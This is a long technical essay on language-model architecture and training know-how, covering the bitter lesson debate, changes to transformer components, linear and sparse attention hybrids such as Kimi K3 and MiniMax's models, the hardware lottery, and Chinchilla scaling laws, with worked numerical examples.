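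Others doubt that starting from scratch is realistic. TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025) reports Karpathy's point that animals are born with brains already shaped by evolution, so they do not learn everything from experience either. OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* adds that discarding the results of evolution and culture would mean repeating the computation that produced them. Rogers argues that the comparison with games is misleading because a Go program can generate any number of games, but a language model cannot generate the facts it is supposed to know, so people have to keep supplying them.

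Tang and colleagues found that, early in training, RL increased the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. That share then levelled off, while the model's success rate on a single attempt kept rising. They conclude that RL cannot supply mathematical ideas missing from pretraining. Patel could take this as evidence that human text is a necessary foundation, and Sutton as evidence that it limits what the model can achieve.

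People can therefore use the same essay to argue for trusting current builders or for doubting them. Builders chose to scale up general methods when many experts preferred to add knowledge by hand. Nielsen quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who describes OpenAI as a company that bet its future on scaling. A supporter can say that builders learned the bitter lesson earlier than most and know best how to apply it. A critic can say that builders now resemble the chess experts of the 1990s, because they rely on human text as those experts relied on the 8,000 features.

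Both sides of this disagreement accept the lesson, but they differ on whether human text is a foundation that later learning can build on or a limit that a different method will avoid. If Sutton is right, know-how about choosing and cleaning text will probably lose its value first. Know-how about running thousands of chips and measuring results should last longer, because a system that learned from experience would still need large amounts of computation and a way to tell whether it had improved.

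## What has stayed and what has changed in the transformer since 2017

Sutton disagrees with today's builders mainly about how models learn. The network itself has been changing too, though more gradually. Tunstall expected the Hugging Face playbook to stay relevant as long as the transformer does, but by late 2026 it is hard to say whether some leading models are still transformers. Their overall structure dates from 2017, but developers have replaced nearly every part, including most of the attention layers in some models.

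### One block of the original design

A transformer is a stack of blocks that have the same structure but different weights. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Fedus, Narang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the equations of the original design before testing changes to it. Each token enters as a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the model tested in that paper. The original design added sines and cosines of the token's position to this vector, because attention on its own treats a text as an unordered set.

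The first half of a block is attention. The model multiplies each token's vector by three tables of learned weights, which gives a query q, a key k and a value v. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token it may use, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In a language model these are the token itself and all earlier ones. A mask rules out later tokens, since the model is supposed to predict them. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is a weighted average of the values:

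output = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector. Without the division by √d, the scores would grow with d and push nearly all the weight onto one token.

Suppose the text is "The dog barked", d is 4, and the model is updating "barked", whose query is (1, 1, 1, 1). With invented keys and values, the calculation runs as follows:

| Token | Key | q·k | q·k / √4 | Weight | Value |
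|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |
| dog | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| barked | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |

The output is 0.09 × (1, 1) + 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1), or (0.76, 0.33). About two thirds of the weight is on "dog", so the new vector for "barked" contains information about what barked.

Each block runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with different weights. It then joins their outputs and multiplies the result by a fourth table. A text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons per head, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

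The block adds the result to the vector that went in. This addition is the residual connection, and because of it each layer only has to learn a correction to what it receives. Normalization follows: the model subtracts the mean of the numbers in the vector, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift, which keeps the numbers in a steady range. A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately:

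f = max(0, sW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

where s is the normalized vector. In the model that Fedus and colleagues tested, this layer expands 768 numbers to 3,072, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the list back to 768. Its two tables hold twice as many weights as the four tables of attention. A second residual connection and normalization complete the block. After the last block, one more table turns each vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

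### Changes for quality and stability

An early change that lasted was to normalize before the attention and feed-forward layers instead of after them. Raschka reports that Xiong and colleagues showed in 2020 that this makes the gradients better behaved at the start of training, so training no longer depends on raising the learning rate slowly and carefully. A year later, Fedus and colleagues wrote that all current implementations had made the switch. But in OLMo 2, the Allen Institute for AI moved normalization back after those layers, though still inside the residual connection, and Google's Gemma 3 normalizes both before and after attention. OLMo 2 also normalizes the queries and keys. Training became more stable, but the published comparison made both changes at once, so it doesn't show how much each one helped.

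Most developers have also simplified the normalization formula by switching to RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. In tests by Fedus and colleagues, it ran about 5 per cent faster and gave a slightly lower loss.

In the feed-forward layer, SwiGLU replaced the rule that sets negative numbers to zero. It multiplies the input by two tables, applies a smooth function to one result and multiplies the two results together, so that one controls how much of the other gets through. Fedus and colleagues found that this change lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.789 without adding parameters or slowing training. Kimi K3 uses another function instead, which Moonshot AI says gives better control of the network's internal values.

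Developers have changed how transformers represent token positions more than once. Relative schemes use the distance between two tokens instead of each token's place in the text, and in the same 2021 tests one of them reached a loss of 1.840, compared with 1.906 for the original sines and cosines. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) later became standard. It rotates each query and key through angles that grow with the token's position, so the dot product of a query and a key depends on how far apart their tokens are.

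Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, points out that K3 has dropped RoPE and uses no position embeddings in any layer, the first frontier-level model to do so as far as Raschka knows. K3 still gets information about token order because the mask hides later tokens and most of its layers process the text in sequence. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, uses a relative-position bias, the same general approach as the 2021 baseline, so experience with an abandoned part can evidently become useful again.

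The residual connection hardly changed for years, but two recent models have altered it. DeepSeek V4 uses manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which widen the path by carrying several parallel vectors per token and mixing them under constraints. K3 uses attention residuals, which replace the plain running sum of earlier layers' outputs with a mix weighted by attention scores. Raschka reports that this improves K3's results slightly but consistently, and adds about 4 per cent to the cost of training and 2 per cent to the cost of use. It is the only new component of K3 that Raschka does not regard as an efficiency measure.

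### Changes for cost

Most changes to attention save memory or computation. As a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so it does not have to recompute them for each new token. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text. Grouped-query attention shrinks it by letting several heads share the same keys and values. A model with 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values needs a quarter of the cache it would need if each head had its own set.

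Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model, compresses the keys and values before storing them and expands them when needed, which takes an extra multiplication. In DeepSeek's tests, it performed slightly better than the original attention, and grouped-query attention performed worse than both. But Raschka notes that other teams had found grouped-query attention about as good as the original. Laboratories can therefore disagree about one part of the design even when they agree on the rest.

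The main change to the feed-forward layer is the mixture of experts. Developers replace the single layer with many, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek V3, each such layer has one expert that is always active and 256 others, from which the router picks eight per token. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, or 5.5 per cent, for each token. A model built this way is cheaper to run than an ordinary model of the same total size and performs better than an ordinary model with the same running cost, so the change belongs in both groups.

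Kimi K3 activates 16 of its 896 experts. Activating so few makes it harder to keep the load even, and an overloaded expert can slow the whole training run. Moonshot AI developed a method that sets the balance directly from the router's scores and removes a sensitive setting. Engineers who learned to tune that setting on earlier models no longer need that skill, but it is still useful to know that imbalance causes trouble.

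Another way to save memory or computation is to compare fewer pairs of tokens. In sliding-window attention, a layer compares each token only with the most recent ones before it. Gemma 2 alternated full-attention layers with sliding-window layers that had a window of 4,096 tokens. Gemma 3 has five sliding-window layers for each full-attention layer and a window of 1,024 tokens, and Google's tests showed little loss of quality. Mistral used sliding windows in earlier models but seems to have abandoned them in Mistral Small 3.1. Raschka speculates that Mistral cared more about speed than memory, and that full attention let it use better-optimised code. Sparse attention, which DeepSeek added in V3.2, uses a learned component to choose which earlier tokens matter, wherever they are in the text.

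All these choices depend on what chips do well. Sasha Rush, a researcher at Cornell Tech and Hugging Face, made this point to Potts in *Podcast episode* (2022). The transformer's inventors chose their form of attention because it was efficient to run, and Rush thought it would be quite a coincidence if the fastest architecture on current hardware were also the cleverest. If he is right, some of what builders know about attention is knowledge about matrix multiplication on GPUs. That knowledge could carry over to a new architecture on the same chips, but it could stop applying if the chips change, even if the architecture stays the same.

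### Most proposed changes did not help

Most proposed changes to the transformer, unlike those above, have not caught on. In 2021 Fedus and colleagues tried to find out why. They rebuilt 51 variants in one codebase and compared them with a baseline of 223 million parameters. The baseline used the original encoder-decoder design, in which one stack processes the input and another generates the output, but with normalization moved earlier and relative positions. They kept the training settings fixed and, where they could, held either parameters or computation roughly constant. After pretraining, they trained each variant further on language understanding, summarisation and question answering, and tested translation separately.

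Most variants brought no meaningful improvement. Those that did tended to be minor changes, such as SwiGLU and RMSNorm, to make the model larger or slower, or to have been developed in the codebase the team was using. The last group is the most troubling for carry-over because it suggests that a finding may not hold even in another team's version of the same network. To check whether they had implemented other people's ideas badly, the team wrote to the creators of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the code was correct.

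A critic could also object that the fixed settings were unfair to changes that needed different ones. The team tried 25 configurations of one disappointing variant, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. Only two beat the first attempt, and none matched the baseline. This is a reasonable answer for that variant, but the team did not repeat the test for the other 50.

The modifications that did best in the small 2021 study have held up well. Gated feed-forward layers, RMSNorm and mixture of experts are now standard in models thousands of times larger than those it tested. Mixture of experts had looked doubtful in 2021 because it added parameters and came from the research team's own codebase. Someone who had used the study to choose parts for a much larger model would have chosen rather well.

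In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models with identical settings and averaged each model's scores on 12 tests. They also trained the baseline three times with different random seeds to measure how much scores vary by chance. Only two changes passed a strict test for improvement, and five made the model clearly worse. Replacing softmax with a simpler function raised the loss by only 2.4 per cent but cut the average score by 16 points, so a builder who looked only at the loss would have thought the change nearly harmless.

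One of the two winners normalized after the feed-forward layer. At 3 billion parameters, its training collapsed under all three random seeds. Xiong and colleagues had described this weakness in deep networks in 2020, so existing knowledge of the components was a better warning here than a new test at smaller scale. The seven other promising changes that Zhao and colleagues tried at 3 billion parameters all still helped, but their ranking changed. The best at the smaller size came sixth, although the ranking is unreliable because each change was run only once.

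In these tests, attention residuals lowered the average score by about 6 points at 1.2 billion parameters and by nearly 7 at 3 billion. An engineer who followed Hugging Face's rule of thumb about changes that hurt small models would have dropped attention residuals, which Moonshot AI found helpful at 2.8 trillion parameters.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some methods that failed in their tests may help at larger scale, and that their fixed settings may put some methods at a disadvantage. Scale is probably not the whole explanation. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a modified form that mixes what each layer changed, instead of the accumulated result. It beat ordinary residual connections in models from 220 million parameters up, and by 8.2 per cent at 7.6 billion. Implementation details seem to matter a lot, as they did in 2021. Zhao and colleagues tested only a simplified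 form of hyper-connections, so its poor result is weak evidence about the version in DeepSeek V4.

### Whether Kimi K3 is still a transformer

Until recently, all these changes left attention recognisable. But according to Raschka, 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it token by token instead of comparing all pairs of tokens. The other 24 use a version of latent attention and still compare each token with every earlier one. The ratio of linear to latent attention layers is about 2.9:1, just below the range of 3:1 to 6:1 that *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) recommends.

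K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI released in November 2026, keeps the 69 linear layers and makes the other 24 sparse. In those layers, a learned selector chooses up to 2,048 earlier positions for each token, or about 0.2 per cent of a million-token text. K3.1 Pro therefore has no full attention layers, though on a short text the sparse layers can still use every token. GLM-5.3-Flash combines the same linear attention with DeepSeek's sparse attention and wider residual path.

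This swap of attention layers had effects elsewhere, so it was not purely modular in Henderson and Clark's sense. Companies that run models often store the keys and values for text that many requests share, such as a long set of instructions, to avoid processing it again. A linear attention layer has no separate keys and values for each token, so Moonshot AI had to write new caching code for vLLM, an open-source program for running models. Engineers' knowledge of normalization or expert routing probably carries over to K3 better than their knowledge of caches, even though the caching software is not part of the network.

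Prediction markets on the transformer's future define the word differently. *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, a question on the play-money prediction site Manifold, counts anything recognisable as a transformer with modifications. A model falls outside that definition only if it differs from transformers as much as they differ from the recurrent networks that came before. K3 would very likely count as a transformer under that rule. It would also count under Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, which requires attention layers to do most of the mixing between tokens and explicitly includes linear attention. But Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* treats a significant fusion of a transformer with other components as a different architecture, and a trader could reasonably put K3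 in that category.

The best-known bet on whether transformers will stay dominant does not define what counts as "Transformer-like". Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, wagered that a model of that kind would hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027, and Rush bet against it. Rush told Potts in October 2022 that the idea for the bet came partly from S4, a promising alternative to the transformer, and partly from preparing a talk on what had changed in the transformer's first five years. Rush concluded at the time that nothing important in the core structure had changed and that code from 2017 would still look much like current code.

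Even so, Rush expected to lose. Teams that train very large models must plan years ahead and avoid big risks, and chipmakers who design for transformers make alternatives harder to try. K3 is some evidence against the first reason, since Moonshot AI tried a linear attention design at 48 billion parameters and then scaled it up nearly sixtyfold.

In April 2026, traders in *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market on the wager, put Frankle's chances at 64 per cent, up from 56 per cent. By November 2025, 19 forecasters on Metaculus, another prediction site, had put the transformer's chances at 98 per cent on a closely related question about the same date. The gap may partly reflect different ideas of what would count as a win, but Manifold uses play money, the Metaculus question had few forecasters, and both figures predate K3.

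In early December 2026 the wager was still unsettled. K3's design was not enough to settle it, because Moonshot AI itself said that K3 trailed the strongest proprietary models at its release, and the companies behind those models publish little about their designs. Rush has reportedly accepted that a mixture of experts counts as a transformer if the experts are transformers. Traders have also asked whether hybrids count, but neither bettor has ruled on them. When Potts asked about diffusion models, which generate output by gradually removing noise and may contain transformer blocks, Rush was unsure whether they would count and said it would be necessary to ask Frankle.

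## Attempts to replace attention

Full attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, and researchers have tried for years to replace it with something that needs less. Linear attention has come furthest and now makes up most of the layers in Kimi K3. Two Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, have built large models with it, though for a while they disagreed about whether it worked. On 30 October 2025, MiniMax explained publicly why it had gone back to full attention, and Moonshot AI reported that its own linear design had beaten full attention.

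### How linear attention works

The exponential function in full attention forces the model to keep every key. If we drop it, along with the division that makes the weights add up to one, we can regroup the sum:

output = Σⱼ (q·kⱼ) vⱼ = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q = Sq

Here vⱼkⱼᵀ is a table of every entry of the value multiplied by every entry of the key. As it reads, the model adds these tables into S, a fixed-size memory, and it retrieves information from S by multiplying it by the current query. The work per token therefore doesn't depend on the text's length. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), linear attention is faster than full attention from about 8,000 tokens.

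The drawback is that the model no longer has the individual keys and values. In Moonshot AI's design, each key and value has 128 entries, so one head's memory contains 128 × 128, or 16,384, numbers. A full-attention head would store that many for just 64 tokens. As codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, keys must overlap after 128 tokens, so a query for one token's value also retrieves parts of other values.

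Simple addition also has no way to correct the memory. The delta rule does, in the three steps that *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) sets out. The model reads what the memory would currently return for the new key, works out the error, and writes a correction:

prediction: p = Sk

error: e = v − p

update: S ← S + β e kᵀ

The model computes β, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. Suppose the memory contains one item, with key (1, 0) and value (4, 2), so the rows of S are (4, 0) and (2, 0). The next token has key (0.6, 0.8) and value (1, 3). The prediction is (2.4, 1.2), because the new key partly overlaps the old one, and the error is (−1.4, 1.8). With β = 1, the update adds −1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) to the first row and 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) to the second. The rows become (3.16, −1.12) and (3.08, 1.44). Reading the memory with each key then gives:

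| | Correct value | After simple addition | After the delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New key | (1, 3) | (3.4, 4.2) | (1, 3) |
| Old key | (4, 2) | (4.6, 3.8) | (3.16, 3.08) |

The delta rule stores the new value exactly but damages the old one. If the keys had been at right angles, neither method would have done any damage. The model makes thousands of these updates in a long text, so it has to learn to give important items keys that overlap as little as possible.

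The rule is also a step of gradient descent. If the loss is half the squared error, ½|Sk − v|², its gradient with respect to S is (Sk − v)kᵀ, and one step with learning rate β gives exactly the update above. The memory is in effect a small model that trains on one example at a time while the main network, whose weights stay fixed, reads the text. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues at Moonshot AI, 2025) extends the comparison to forgetting. An earlier design, Gated DeltaNet, shrinks the whole memory slightly before each update, which the paper likens to weight decay. The paper's own design, Kimi Delta Attention, gives each entry of the key its own rate of forgetting. Builders who understand learning rates and weight decay can therefore apply some of the same ideas to a part that has replaced attention.

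Even with these improvements, purely linear models are generally worse at recalling details from long texts, as Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*. Developers therefore usually build hybrids, which keep full attention in some of the layers. MiniMax and Moonshot AI both did this, with the following results:

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token | Attention |
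|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | 456 billion | 45.9 billion | 7 linear layers to 1 full |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | 230 billion | 9.8 billion | Full |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2026 | about 428 billion | about 23 billion | Sparse |
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 48 billion | 3 billion | 3 linear layers to 1 full |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | About 3 linear layers to 1 full |

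### MiniMax goes back to full attention

MiniMax started with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention without a delta rule. *MiniMax-01* (2025) reports promising tests of 1-billion-parameter hybrids in which one layer in eight used full attention. The company scaled the design to 456 billion parameters in MiniMax-Text-01. According to systems-analysis.ru, M1 kept that architecture and added large-scale RL.

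In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, which MiniMax (2025) also posted on Hugging Face, M2's pretraining lead, Haohai Sun, recalls that the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, including MMLU for general knowledge and LongBench for long texts. At larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning (combining several facts to reach an answer). The team designed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up on them. But nobody knew whether those tests would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether the team had missed other weaknesses. RL training of M1 also exposed serious problems with numerical precision.

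M2 therefore used full attention in all 62 layers. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the team also tried a hybrid with sliding windows before settling on this design. The hybrid scored 85.6 on MMLU, against 85.5 for full attention. On a test of finding the most common words in a text, both scored 99 at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens the hybrid fell to 72 and full attention only to 90. After fine-tuning, full attention scored 54.7 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, against 50.2 for the hybrid, but the hybrid did better on some other agent tests. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, reads these results as more nuanced than a simple win for full attention.

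These figures concern sliding windows, so they are not direct evidence against linear attention. They also come from converting a model that had begun its training with full attention. Sun's explanation is that some heads had learned early in pretraining to retrieve information from anywhere in the text, and later training could hardly change them. Keeping full attention for those heads might have helped, but Sun thought it nearly impossible for people to identify them all. Lan and colleagues have since automated a similar choice. Their method considers all the layers together and learns which ones most need full attention, using only 20 million tokens.

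Another laboratory had more success with sliding windows. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a hybrid that matched or beat full attention after its developers added a learned term that lets an attention head give little weight to every token. MiniMax had tried a related fix, and Sun denied that this was the problem. The two experienced teams reached opposite conclusions about much the same component, perhaps because they trained it differently.

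MiniMax used sparse attention for M3 rather than returning to linear attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu et al., 2026) describes a small selector that scores all the earlier tokens, groups them into blocks of 128 and picks 16 blocks for each new token. The model then applies ordinary attention to the tokens in those blocks, at most 2,048 in total. It still stores every key and value, so a token that the selector skips now is available later, whereas a linear memory may already have overwritten it. The selector's computation still grows with the square of the text's length, but it is a small part of the total until texts become very long.

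Lai and colleagues compared this design with full attention by training a 109-billion-parameter model with each, from scratch, on 3 trillion tokens. The two models performed about equally well, and at a context length of a million tokens the sparse one needed 28.4 times less attention computation per token. MiniMax was a little more cautious in its announcement of M3, writing that sparse attention had matched full attention on the vast majority of capabilities.

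### Moonshot AI's matched comparison

Zhang and colleagues trained three 48-billion-parameter models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. One used full attention throughout, in the compressed form that DeepSeek introduced. The other two were hybrids, one with Gated DeltaNet and one with Kimi Delta Attention. The Kimi hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against 47.2 for full attention, and averaged 54.5 on long-context tests, against 52.2. It also improved faster in RL on mathematics problems. Because only a quarter of its layers kept a growing cache, it used up to 75 per cent less cache memory, and it generated text up to 6 times as fast with a context of a million tokens.

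The abstract reports gains on every task tested, but the paper's tables include some losses. One that is relevant to MiniMax's experience is on Frames, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, where full attention scored 60.5 and the hybrid scored 58.8. The difference is small and may be noise. Still, the hybrid's largest gain in the long-context comparison was on a retrieval task, not on multi-hop reasoning.

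Moonshot AI also tested how much full attention to keep. In smaller models, ratios of three and seven linear layers to one full layer gave the same perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on training data, 9.23. On separate validation text, the 3:1 model did best, at 5.65, against 5.70 for 7:1 and 5.77 for full attention alone. A team with only the training figures would have had no reason to prefer 3:1 to 7:1, which needs less compute and which MiniMax had used.

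The company then scaled the design up in Kimi K3, using a modified version of the same mechanism. SGLang, an open-source project for running models, calculates that K3's cache grows by 27 kilobytes per token, compared with 105 if all its layers used compressed full attention. At a million tokens, the cache would take up about 27 gigabytes instead of about 105. K3 is more efficient than Kimi K2, but this doesn't show whether linear attention is better, because Moonshot AI changed much else as well.

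### Which know-how misled and which helped

Two kinds of know-how failed MiniMax at once. Its small-scale experiments did not predict the large model's weakness, and its benchmarks could not detect it. Hugging Face's advice to follow up with a longer test would have helped only if that test had included questions that exposed the weakness. Sun also warns that results can reverse when the training data changes, so an experiment on last month's data may give the wrong answer for this month's.

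Moonshot AI's experience is more encouraging for carry-over. In scaling experiments on models with up to 1.7 billion active parameters, the team carefully tuned the training settings for full attention. It then used the same settings for a hybrid that differed only in its attention layers, three quarters of which were of a new kind. The hybrid still needed less computation to reach the same loss, so know-how about optimizers, data and expert routing from full-attention models evidently worked in the hybrid too. The team expects that tuning the settings for the hybrid would improve it further.

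Both companies had trouble with systems know-how. Sun says that in late 2025 linear attention made it harder to store the memory at low precision, reuse work on text that many requests share, and have a component that takes little compute draft several tokens for the main model to check. *Kimi Linear* describes its components as compatible with existing caching software, but K3 still needed new caching code.

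The two companies' results are hard to compare because they used different forms of linear attention, in different proportions, on different data. MiniMax noticed the weakness only at larger scale, so Moonshot AI's matched test at 48 billion parameters might have been too small to reveal it. I think the results differ because Moonshot AI had a better mechanism and kept more full attention, but nobody has published an experiment that separates these two explanations.

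### What theory and controlled tests add

In *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) prove that linear layers cannot fully replace the missing attention layers in a hybrid. Their task is a chain of L lookups, each of which depends on the result of the one before, like finding a person's manager, then the manager's office, then the office's city. The network has to complete the chain in a single pass, without writing anything down. A network with L + 1 full attention layers can do it. A hybrid with L − 1 full layers cannot, even with 2^(3L²) linear layers after each one, provided that

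Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L−2))

where H is the number of heads per layer, d the size of each head, p the number of bits of precision and n the length of the text. For a chain of two lookups, three full layers are enough, but one full layer followed by 4,096 linear layers is not.

Only extremely long texts meet that condition. With L = 2 the exponent is 1/1,024, so even if Hdp were only 2, the text would need at least 2^1,024 tokens, a number with more than 300 digits. The true threshold may be far lower, but the theorem does not show that any existing hybrid will fail on a text of realistic length. Ye and colleagues describe the task as theoretical. K3 also has 24 full layers, which by the same theory could be enough for a chain of 23 lookups, if training produced suitable weights. A reasoning model can also write down each intermediate result, so it does not have to complete the chain in one pass.

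Experiments at realistic lengths give more reason for concern about purely linear models. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens each, tuning the learning rate for every design. The 8-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet averaged 68.0 on 13 standard benchmarks, and the transformer averaged 66.9. Allen-Zhu then gave the models a few short statements of people's birth years, mixed with unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. Even with only 500 tokens of unrelated text, every linear model did worse than the transformers of its size. The standard benchmarks did not reveal this weakness because they largely test knowledge stored in the weights, not recall from the text.

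These models were not hybrids, so the result helps explain why developers keep some full attention, but it does not show that hybrids fail. Allen-Zhu also tried a simple two-step question: if Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, when was Bob born? None of the models, including the transformers, could reliably beat guessing when they had to answer immediately. The multi-hop reasoning weakness that MiniMax found may therefore be impossible to study in models of this size, even though each of the largest runs cost about $100,000.

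The same experiments cast doubt on the delta rule. When Allen-Zhu added a component that takes little compute and mixes each token with the three before it, a linear model without the delta rule came within 0.3 points of one that had it. Much of the rule's benefit on benchmarks may therefore come from making nearby tokens easier to use rather than from correcting the memory. However, *Kimi Linear* reports that Mamba2, a linear design that forgets but has no delta rule, failed every task in small synthetic tests of copying and recall. Builders can evidently know that a part works without agreeing on why, which makes it harder to predict whether it will work in a different system.

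For know-how about testing, the most useful finding may be that a small experiment can reveal differences between designs that a much larger one misses, if it isolates the right ability. Allen-Zhu had already predicted several of these differences from artificial tasks on models with under 100 million parameters, while ordinary training of 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens had failed to reveal them.

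### More distant designs

Linear and sparse attention leave most of the transformer in place. Some researchers want to change how the model generates text or where it reasons.

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blank tokens and fills them in over several rounds, predicting many positions at once and keeping the predictions it is most confident about. Each position can use the text on both sides of it. The network inside is usually still a transformer, so know-how about its parts and about running many chips carries over fairly well, but know-how about generation does not. The usual cache relies on earlier tokens staying fixed, and common RL methods need the probability of a whole answer, which is easy to calculate for a model that writes from left to right but not for one that fills in blanks. "Large Language Diffusion Models" (2025) reports that LLaDA, a diffusion model with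 8 billion parameters trained from scratch, was competitive with a left-to-right transformer of the same size. Its successor, LLaDA2.0, reached 100 billion parameters, but it was made by converting models that had already learned to predict the next token.

Another approach lets a model reason in its hidden states, the vectors inside the network, instead of in written words. In Coconut, a method that Meta researchers published in 2024, the model feeds its last hidden vector back in as the next input without turning it into a token. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs the same group of layers repeatedly, so its depth is not fixed as it is in an ordinary transformer. Engineers could reuse most of what they know about layers and optimizers, but they would lose the written reasoning they now read to find out why a model made a mistake.

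Pathway, a company that describes its work as post-transformer, published a design called Dragon Hatchling in 2025. It consists of many neuron-like units. The connection between two units grows stronger when they are active together, and these changing connections act as the model's short-term memory. To run the design on ordinary chips, Pathway implemented it as a form of linear attention, so it is closer to the mechanism above than the biological description suggests. The company reported results similar to those of a GPT-2-style transformer at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. MiniMax's hybrid also looked promising at 1 billion, so these results are little evidence about performance at the frontier.

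### The hardware lottery

Attention may have survived so many challenges because it is the best design, or because it suits the available chips and software. Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* argues that a research idea can win for the second reason even when it is no better than the alternatives. Researchers had the main ideas for training neural networks by the 1980s, for example, but the networks became dominant only after 2012, when researchers began to train them on graphics chips developed for video games.

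Existing hardware and software now suit attention, an advantage that neural networks once lacked. Sun notes that many linear designs spend much of their time moving data, which leaves a large part of the chip's computing power idle. Lai and colleagues chose sparse attention partly to reuse existing software and hardware. Their model needed 28.4 times less computation, but even with specially written software it was only 14.2 times as fast at reading a million-token text and 7.6 times as fast at generating from it. A less well-funded team with an equally good idea might have seen no improvement and given up.

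Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose we initially give attention a 50 per cent chance of being the best design, and a 95 per cent chance of staying dominant if it is. If a worse design would stay dominant only 20 per cent of the time, attention's survival should raise our confidence that it is the best design from 50 to 83 per cent. If mature chips and software would keep a worse design dominant 80 per cent of the time, our confidence should rise only to 54 per cent.

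Challengers can overcome attention's hardware advantage. The delta rule updates the memory one token at a time, which suits current chips poorly, but Moonshot AI reorganised the calculation so that chips could process tokens in groups using fast matrix multiplication. The challengers that succeed therefore tend to be those that engineers can adapt to the same hardware.

Whether builders' knowledge will carry over depends more on which design companies use than on which design is best. Mature chips and software already support attention, which is a fairly good reason to expect the next system to use something similar, though a poor reason to think that attention is the best design. That expectation is weaker for a system several generations away, because chipmakers can change their designs in that time.

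## Scaling laws and how far they carry over

MiniMax's small experiments did not reveal the weakness of its large hybrid model, but builders still have to rely on small experiments. The most systematic way to use them is to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from computation, model size or data. The best-known laws for language models date from 2020 and 2022, long enough ago to see which parts have lasted.

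### How builders make a scaling law

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) examines how large a model to train with a given amount of computation. Researchers count computation in FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOPs, because each parameter is used in roughly two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and four when the training algorithm calculates the corrections. With a fixed number of FLOPs, a larger model must therefore be trained on less text.

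The team chose nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, and trained models of many sizes at each. The smallest models had too few parameters and the largest saw too little text, so loss was lowest at a size in between. The team estimated this best size for each budget by fitting a parabola to the losses. It then fitted a power law to the nine estimates and extended it to 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, the budget of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher and nearly 200 times the largest budget tested.

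In another method, the team fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text completely. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They give these predictions for Gopher and for Chinchilla, the model that the team trained to test its advice:

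| | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

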